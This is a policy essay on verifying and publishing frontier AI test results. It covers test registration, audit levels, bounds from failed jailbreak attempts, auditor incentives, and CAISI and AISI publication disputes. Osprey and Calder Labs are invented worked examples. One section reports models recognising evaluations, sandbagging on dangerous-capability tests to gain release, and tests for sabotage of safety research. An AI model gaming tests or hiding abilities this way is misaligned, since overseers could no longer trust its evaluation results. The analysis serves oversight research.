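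Independent tests take from a few weeks to several months, and some already happen before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model before Anthropic released it. Developers worry that deeper access could leak their secrets, and testers worry that developers will see the test questions and train on them. Existing technology protects both sides, but as of January 2026 Anthropic and AISI had tried it together only on small systems outside commercial use.

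Independent tests are better at showing what a system can do than what it can't. A tester who gets Osprey to write a working attack on a computer network has shown that it can, but if the tester fails, somebody with better tools or more time might still succeed.

### Tests that nobody reported

A verifier who checks every figure in a developer's report may still miss a test that the developer left out. Drug regulation offers unusually good evidence of how much such omissions can matter. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials it will rely on before it knows the results, so the agency's files include trials that failed.

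*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
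| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's file. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the file. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held results back or journal editors had rejected them. Either way, checking the published trials one at a time would not have revealed the 23 missing ones.

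An AI verifier could build a similar file by having developers register each test on the standard list, and how they will score it, before running it. The verifier would then compare the register with the logs. This system would be harder to run than the FDA's. A drug trial is difficult to hide because it takes months and involves hundreds of patients, but a developer can run an AI test in an afternoon and may run thousands while building a model. Registering all of them would be pointless, so it seems more practical to have developers start registering tests once they have a candidate for release, and record how many times they ran each listed test on it.

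### Assurance levels

The public also needs a short way to describe how thorough a verification was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four AI assurance levels. Each level applies to a whole audit, which usually combines several kinds of checks.

| Level | Time | What auditors rely on | What they can detect | What they would probably miss |
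|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box tests of several versions; selected internal documents; the company's word on much else | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; concealment; undisclosed models |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box tests; staff interviews; decision records; repeats of some company tests | Sloppy practice; favourable selection of results | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
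| 3, high | Years, continuously | White-box access; monitoring of computing use; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuously | Tamper-evident hardware and logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

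Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe level 1 as the best of existing practice, level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The level 1 estimate may be too low for models that work as agents. METR's six-day investigation used $400,000 in computing credits alone, although it involved an unusual number of records.

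For a pre-release record, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Developers release new models every few months, and a level 2 audit could take that long. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests timing each check by how quickly its subject changes. Ownership, governance, security and how the company makes release decisions change slowly, so a verifier can examine them once or twice a year. Only the facts about the new model have to wait until the model exists. Calder's verifier could already know the company, its logging system and its staff when the release candidate arrived, and spend the remaining weeks on the tests.

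This would require more verifiers than there are now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Singer and colleagues think the law's "trust but verify" approach will generate evidence for better laws later, at a time when acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on officials checking what companies disclose, and SB 53 requires no routine checks.

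### What 0 out of 300 means

According to Calder's record, specialists tried 300 times to get past Osprey's biology safeguards and never succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, since 300 attempts may miss a rare weakness. A statistician would ask for the highest success rate at which 300 straight failures would still be plausible.

Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

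- (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05
- 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300 × *p* ≈ 3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If the true success rate were above 1%, 300 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. This bound follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when there are no successes in *n* attempts.

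Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker who can try 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to lower the upper bound on that rate to one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts by people rarely are. Suppose each of Calder's six specialists spent their 50 attempts on variations of one idea. If all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to six attempts, and solving (1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 39%.

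The remaining assumption, that the chance of success stays the same, does not hold for real attackers. They learn from each refusal what the filter reacts to and change their approach. Once somebody finds a method that works, it may succeed nearly every time, and other people can copy it. A sample of failed attempts, however large, gives no upper bound on the success rate of a method it did not include. Calder's specialists worked only in English, so their result provides very little evidence about attacks in Hindi.

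The 1% bound therefore applies only to attempts like the 300 the specialists made. The record would be more informative if it also gave the number of distinct methods they tried and, for any successful bypass, the hours of skilled work it took. An official would find "no bypass after 60 working days by specialists" more useful than "below 1%", which makes it easy to forget that the result depends on who attacked the system.

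### The wrong version and the weak test

A correct result can mislead if the released version differs from the one the verifier tested, which may have been stronger or weaker. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Safeguards also change late. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes how OpenAI noticed that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its rules, and adjusted what they refuse. Any safeguard test run before that fix measured a different product.

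A verifier can deal with much of this by freezing the release candidate. Calder would compute a code from the contents of the model's files, as Replicate does for its customers, and list the hidden instructions, filters and tools that surround the model. On release day the verifier would compare the codes and the list, then send a set of test requests through an ordinary customer account. A mismatch would put the entry on hold. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when something material changes, though they concede that nobody has agreed what counts as material for AI.

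The testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability. Osprey completed 12 of 40 cyber tasks with up to ten tries each. Suppose it completed 6 on the first try, 10 within five tries and 12 within ten. The total was then still rising when the testers stopped, so 12 is not the model's limit. If the total had instead stayed at 12 from the fourth try onwards, extra tries would probably not have helped, although better tools or more training still might have. Publishing how the score rose with the number of tries is more informative than publishing only the final score, and it takes almost no extra work because the testers already have the data.

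### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This has become harder to avoid during 2026. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. Phoenix Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese article on the findings, says that in 96% of the runs in one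 pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also gave more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested, as opposed to only having the suspicion. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of them the score was 6 or higher, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't correct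 for the effect.

Osprey's record shows why the correction could matter. The model followed Calder's behaviour document in 870 of 1,000 test conversations. Suppose it recognised 600 of the conversations as tests and followed the document in 570 of them, or 95%, but in only 300 of the other 400, or 75%. The published figure would be 87%, while customers might get something closer to 75%. (The 400 conversations might also have been harder in other ways, so even this comparison would need care.)

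Tests of how a model tends to behave are probably affected most when the model recognizes that it is being tested, because it can behave well just for the test. Tests of ability are somewhat safer because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, but it can hide one it has, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because people told it to. It might do this to improve its chances of being released. Filters that are separate from the model should be affected least, because they react to the content of a request whether or not the model recognizes a test.

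Testers can partly address a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real conversations that users have agreed to share. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress signs of suspicion there and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for deception, warns that a model's awareness of testing can directly undermine the value of the results unless testers mitigate it. Anthropic now combines behavioural tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the model's internals. The public record should at least report behaviour results separately for runs in which the model did and did not appear to suspect a test. If it appeared to suspect one in nearly every run, the entry should state that there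 are too few other runs for a useful comparison.

### Who hires the verifier

Even good methods fail if the verifier has a reason to overlook what they reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers often pay for assessments of their own models, and warns that auditors who compete for such contracts may end up rubber-stamping. The best test of how to fix this problem comes from pollution control.

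In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting kinds of industrial plant had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants picked the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' incentives:

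- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had other engineers repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

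The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. All the main American rules for AI auditors leave out the first two changes. Under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would have each very large developer hire its own licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

In other respects the federal bill would give IVOs broad powers. According to Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, and could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it. It would judge safeguards by whether they ensured that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill would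 also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

A licensed IVO has its license to lose as well as its client. But the developer chooses which licensed IVO to hire, so an IVO that wants to keep the contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct form of this incentive, because an auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds this year can still worry about losing next year's contract.

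California has begun regulating AI auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, SB 813 lets qualified organisations seek state recognition as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state AI laws to register. Those auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, though Newsom has since ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to be audited. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them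 because international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The Gujarat remedies would work better for a record of facts than for the IVO's task. A second verifier can repeat a sample of Osprey's tests or recount its training records, just as an engineer can measure the same chimney twice, so a regulator could pay verifiers for accuracy. An opinion that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks cannot be checked this way, because a second IVO might disagree in good faith. Repeating checks would also require access to the original evidence, and officials in Illinois will receive only redacted audit reports.

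A shortage of independent verifiers would limit random assignment. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI verifier with five equal clients would get 20% from each, and there may not be many more than five frontier developers. Some experts also go to work for the developers. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI. With so few experts, a regulator might have to choose at random among only two or three qualified organisations.

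Central payment is easier to arrange. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would pay the verifiers at a fixed rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions this option and payment by insurers, who lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but recommends more research before choosing. Whoever pays the verifiers should also pay for their computing credits. OpenAI gave METR $400,000 in credits, and a verifier that depends on such gifts can run only the tests that the developer is willing to fund.

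## Who should publish, and what keeps the publisher independent?

Careful verification is of little use if someone with political power can block publication of the results. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lost control of its publications in 2026. AISI, its British counterpart, still publishes, but it needs the developers' consent to test the leading American models before release.

### How CAISI lost control of its reports

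CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, and tests American models under voluntary agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

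The centre did publish assessments of Chinese models. After its DeepSeek report of September 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model but behind the leading American ones. It published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

By then the White House had already intervened. In April it removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. In May, White House officials had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

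President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary review of up to 30 days comes before developers release a covered model to "other trusted partners", so it can end well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

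The order rules out mandatory licensing. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but includes no plan to inform the public. It doesn't name CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

About a week later, officials reportedly gave the instruction to stop publishing. Hindustan Times names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of them and says the instruction was to apply while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, but this did not explain why the reports had to stop. National security is the most likely reason, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker. But people familiar with the matter also described a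 struggle inside the administration over who would control the evaluations.

The White House finalised the review framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says revealed the framework "very partly".

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the third head of the centre to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NIST's director has been acting head since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to have three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official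 attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, AP wrote that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which suggests at least part of the plan went ahead.

Critics told AP they feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most powerful models days before the government cut off access to it in June, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. An office in the White House might have had more influence, but it would have found it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the president.

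Trump fired Cairncross in mid-November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. Clayton, who also oversees the US intelligence agencies, will run the office until the Senate confirms a successor (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Nobody appears to have announced that the centre may publish freely again. The centre released draft guidance on 24 November, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the guidance is about how to run tests. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.)

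### What still came out

The halt was not complete, as CAISI published at least two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, and covers a model Z.ai had released in June.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a good example of what an official publisher can add. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI repeated two of the company's other tests and got matching results. But GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that it could not have seen in training. CAISI also reported results in the model's favour, such as better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download).

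On 23 July, CAISI and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the closest case here to disclosure before release. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier but planned to post its files by 27 July, so the public had official results a few days before anybody could download it. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models (CAISI, 2026).

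These reports include American models mainly for comparison. A reader can learn that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, but only because CAISI was writing about GLM-5.2. If a government publishes its assessments of foreign models but not of domestic ones, the public record will be biased even if every report in it is accurate. The missing antidepressant trials biased the record on those drugs in a similar way.

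Some findings about Chinese models are no longer published either. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda or censorship.

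In June, Republican Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role, but argued that open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August, a group of senators asked for a clear public framework to replace what the Office of Senator Warner (2026) called "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. They worried that customers would find Chinese models more predictable.

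NIST's list of AI news in early December shows no model assessment after Kimi K3. The list also omits GLM-5.2, so it may be incomplete.

### AISI and access by consent

AISI has more money and staff than CAISI, and nobody appears to have told it to stop publishing. Its weak point is that, like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so a developer can refuse to give it access to a model.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, and for the first time it left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and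 that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had not singled out AISI in the Mythos case, since the company had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and was in daily contact with developers. The explanation is plausible, but in giving it de Zoete concedes the main problem, which is that a foreign company or government can decide what a British public body gets to examine.

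The interruption was short, and by November AISI was testing Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a publisher that needs a developer's goodwill to test the next model has a reason to soften what it publishes about this one, even if nobody asks it to.

Open-weight models avoid this problem. The UK AI Security Institute published results in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it could have tested both without asking the developers. This may partly explain why official bodies have published so much about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. The leading American models are closed, so a tester needs the developer's help to examine them before release.

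### What independence requires

The two institutes failed in different ways, so a publisher needs several kinds of protection:

| Condition | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to publish | No; officials reportedly halted its reports | None apparent; it publishes by choice |
| Right of access to models | No; voluntary agreements | No; developers left it out in September 2026 |
| Fixed release calendar | No | No |
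| Secure funding and leadership | No; acting head, small budget | Better funded; no fixed protection apparent |
| No political clearance | No | No known interference, but it is part of the government |
| Public log of corrections | No full log apparent | No full log apparent |

A duty to publish matters most for CAISI. Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes leading evaluations but does not mention publishing the results. If the law required publication, an official who wanted to withhold an assessment would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or break it and risk a lawsuit.

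The duty can exempt real secrets. De Mooy points out that for decades export-control rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its methods classified. Under the same approach to AI, the government would classify particular technical findings but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. De Mooy also proposes a public log of waivers, and a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general if the reviewing body fails to report.

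A right of access would have helped AISI more. Such a right is easiest to enforce where the developer is based. The UK could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might respond by delaying its UK launch, and the publisher would have nothing to report when the model came out elsewhere.

The release calendar has to prevent officials from delaying bad news. Since AI developers choose their own launch dates, the calendar would have to start from the developer's notice. Suppose Calder Labs, the invented company from the sample record, gives notice on 8 February that it will release Osprey 3 on 15 March. The publisher must then post the record on 8 March, leaving a visible blank for anything unfinished rather than holding back the whole record because one test is late. If Calder wants to launch earlier, it has to give notice again, which restarts the schedule.

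Funding determines how many blanks there will be. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a loan raises this year's total to about $15 million. AISI receives roughly six times as much and has more than three times the staff. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used $400,000 in computing credits, so 25 such investigations would use up CAISI's whole annual appropriation and leave nothing for staff. Anthropic and OpenAI released four new models in September alone. A levy on developers, set by law, would be more secure than an annual appropriation if the companies could not withhold it.

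The head of the publisher should have a fixed term and be protected from dismissal for publishing an unwelcome result. This protection may be hard to guarantee in the US, where presidents have claimed broad powers to remove officials.

Publishing without political clearance means that nobody outside the publisher can change or delay the text. Security officials would still need to check it for secrets, but they could do so within a set number of days, and the publisher could label each removal. Ministers or White House staff might reasonably see a record shortly before publication to prepare for questions, but they should not be able to edit it.

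The publisher should record every correction in a public log, with the old entry, the new one and the reason. The page for the joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, lists a CAISI update on 12 August but not what changed. Readers who relied on the July version can't tell whether the update was trivial.

### Statistics agencies as a model

Official statistics agencies already work under many of these rules. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the dates of its monthly jobs reports in advance, under a government-wide directive on economic indicators. The president's economic advisers see the figures shortly before publication, but they cannot change the date or the numbers. When the bureau revises earlier figures, it publishes and explains the revisions.

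These rules have survived some political pressure. On 1 August 2025, Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, and the next report still came out on schedule. CAISI also lost its leaders, but it never had a schedule for reporting on the risks of American models. A schedule can't keep reports on time when an agency has no money, though. The government shutdown that autumn delayed another jobs report by almost seven weeks.

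The comparison with AI fails in a few ways. A jobs report describes the whole economy, and the bureau protects the identity of the businesses that supply the data. A record on Osprey would name one company, which might lose billions of dollars and would contest it line by line. Statisticians have also had decades to agree on what counts as unemployment, while methods for testing AI can become outdated within months. A publisher modelled on a statistics agency would need a way to change its measures between models without appearing to favour whichever company came next.

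### Securities review as a model

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff check whether the statement covers the required subjects and send written comments, for example asking the company to explain a risk or fix an inconsistency. The company replies and amends the statement until the staff are satisfied.

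The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the law forbids anyone from claiming that the SEC has approved them. After the review, the SEC publishes its comments and the company's replies. An AI publisher could work the same way. It would ask Calder why the cyber test had no human comparison, reject any field left empty without a reason, and later publish the exchange, but it would not decide whether Osprey was safe enough to buy.

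By law, a registration statement takes effect automatically after 20 days, but companies nearly always agree to wait for the SEC because they don't want to sell shares over the staff's objections. An AI developer might also agree to wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so a legal deadline may not stop a powerful publisher from delaying a release.

The main weakness of the comparison is that SEC staff check whether a disclosure is complete and clear, and mostly leave its accuracy to auditors and the courts. AI verifiers have no standards as settled as the accounting standards auditors use, and the courts would be little help after a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay. Securities-style review is therefore useful only in addition to the independent checks that an AI record needs.

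### Who could do the job

OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI and require an evaluation there before release, with a deadline after which the developer could release the system anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. It also argues that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess systems faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The best argument for choosing a testing institute as the publisher is its existing expertise. But OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it tests, and a publisher that also runs the tests has a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

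Moving CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, would solve only part of the problem. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of such a move. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The War Department would probably be even more secretive, though. NIST also lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's duties, which is hard to reconcile with being a neutral publisher.

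A regulator could get access more easily because it could refuse to allow a model's release. Anthropic has proposed a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. This may be a good way to prevent disasters, but it makes the regulator a poor publisher. Once it had approved Osprey, every problem in the record would look like evidence that it had made a mistake. Developers would also have more reason to dispute each entry if it could keep them from releasing a model.

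Licensed private verifiers can supply skills that the government lacks, and an early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan legislation would have had CAISI license and oversee them. But AP points out that the AI companies that hire these verifiers can also drop them. Private verifiers are therefore better suited to checking facts than to deciding which facts the public sees.

An international body could give every country the same record. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can test a model together and publish one result, and AISI argues that no country can deal with these risks alone. But the White House reportedly would not let its closest partner see American models first, so an international body is unlikely to get early access soon. It could still agree on a common format for national publishers to fill in.

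The most promising option seems to be a small publisher created by statute, with a statistics agency's calendar and protections and the SEC's practice of checking for gaps. It would get its facts from government testers and private verifiers and have no power to approve or block a model. None of the federal proposals described here would create such a publisher. A state office could start sooner and would be outside the White House's control. New York's DIGIT is the closest candidate, but it has no clear right to test a model before release, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop the state from adding that right.

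## How can the information be presented neutrally?

Even a publisher free from political pressure can mislead readers without printing anything false. It has to choose which results to put on the first page, what to compare them with and how to word them, and each choice can help or harm a company.

### How accurate statements can mislead

The choice of tests may matter most. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) used a different set of tests and put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Real scores can support either conclusion. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests (97% to 92% on one) but lost on both software tests (44% to 60% on one).

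The comparison group can matter just as much. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A headline could accurately call it safer than its Chinese rivals or riskier than its American ones. Order probably matters too. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 refuses malicious questions about cyberattacks but complies with requests to build working exploits. Reversing that sentence would put the more reassuring finding last.

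Ratios leave out the numbers behind them. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic reports the underlying shares as 5% and 12% for DeepSeek's models and 2% to 3% for the American ones. A reader who sees only "four times" can't tell whether the models repeated propaganda in most of their answers or in a few.

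Reversing a comparison also changes the percentage. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. But 35% less means the American model costs 65 cents for every dollar spent on DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's costs 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 times as much, or 54% more. NIST could have made this mistake less likely by printing both prices.

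### Four ways to report one test

The record for the invented Osprey 3 lists 0 successful bypasses of its biology safeguards in 300 attempts. A publisher could describe this in at least four accurate ways:

| Wording | What a reader may conclude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Osprey 3's biology safeguards withstood all 300 attacks" | The safeguards work | Who attacked, for how long and in what language |
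| "Six specialists could not get past the safeguards in 10 days" | If experts can't do it, amateurs have no chance | Other methods, other languages and more time |
| "The test cannot rule out that 1 in 100 similar attacks would succeed" | The safeguards sometimes fail | Nobody succeeded |
| "Testers did not try the safeguards in any language except English" | Calder was careless | The whole result in English |

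The third version uses the 1% upper bound from the rule of three.

A fairer entry would be: "In February 2027, six specialists made 300 attempts in English, over 10 days, to get past the biology safeguards. None succeeded. Other methods might work, and nobody tested other languages." Journalists will probably shorten this, so the publisher should also supply a short version, such as "0 of 300 attempts succeeded (English only, 10 days)".

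CAISI reported a similar result for GLM-5.2. Publicly available attacks never hijacked the model, meaning they never got it to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document. In the same sentence, CAISI reported the result of a harder test, in which software searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The first result alone would have been true but much too reassuring.

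These examples suggest some rules for wording:

- Describe the test, not the model. Write "none of 300 attempts succeeded" rather than "the model is secure".
- Give counts with their totals, and give both figures before any ratio.
- Put the main limitation next to the result.
- Choose the comparison models and the order of entries before seeing the results, by a rule that applies to every developer.
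- Leave out words that pass judgment, such as "only", "robust" or "alarming".
- Use a number instead of "rare" or "likely" wherever one exists.

Research on medicines supports the last rule. The systematic review *Words or numbers?* covers ten randomised studies of drug leaflets that differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or in figures. People who read words such as "common" tended to overestimate the risk. Presentation can also affect professionals. *Developing principles for sharing information about potential trial intervention benefits and harms* cites a study in which pharmacists changed the treatments they provided depending on how the risks were presented to them.

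### The Drug Facts Box

The best-known attempt at a neutral table is the Drug Facts Box, developed by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin. It covers one use of one drug on a single page and shows the benefits and harms side by side, in numbers. Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of it in 2009. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that in randomised trials, people given the box understood the drugs better and made more informed choices than those given standard drug information. Woloshin co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent judgment, but random assignment makes the finding hard to dismiss.

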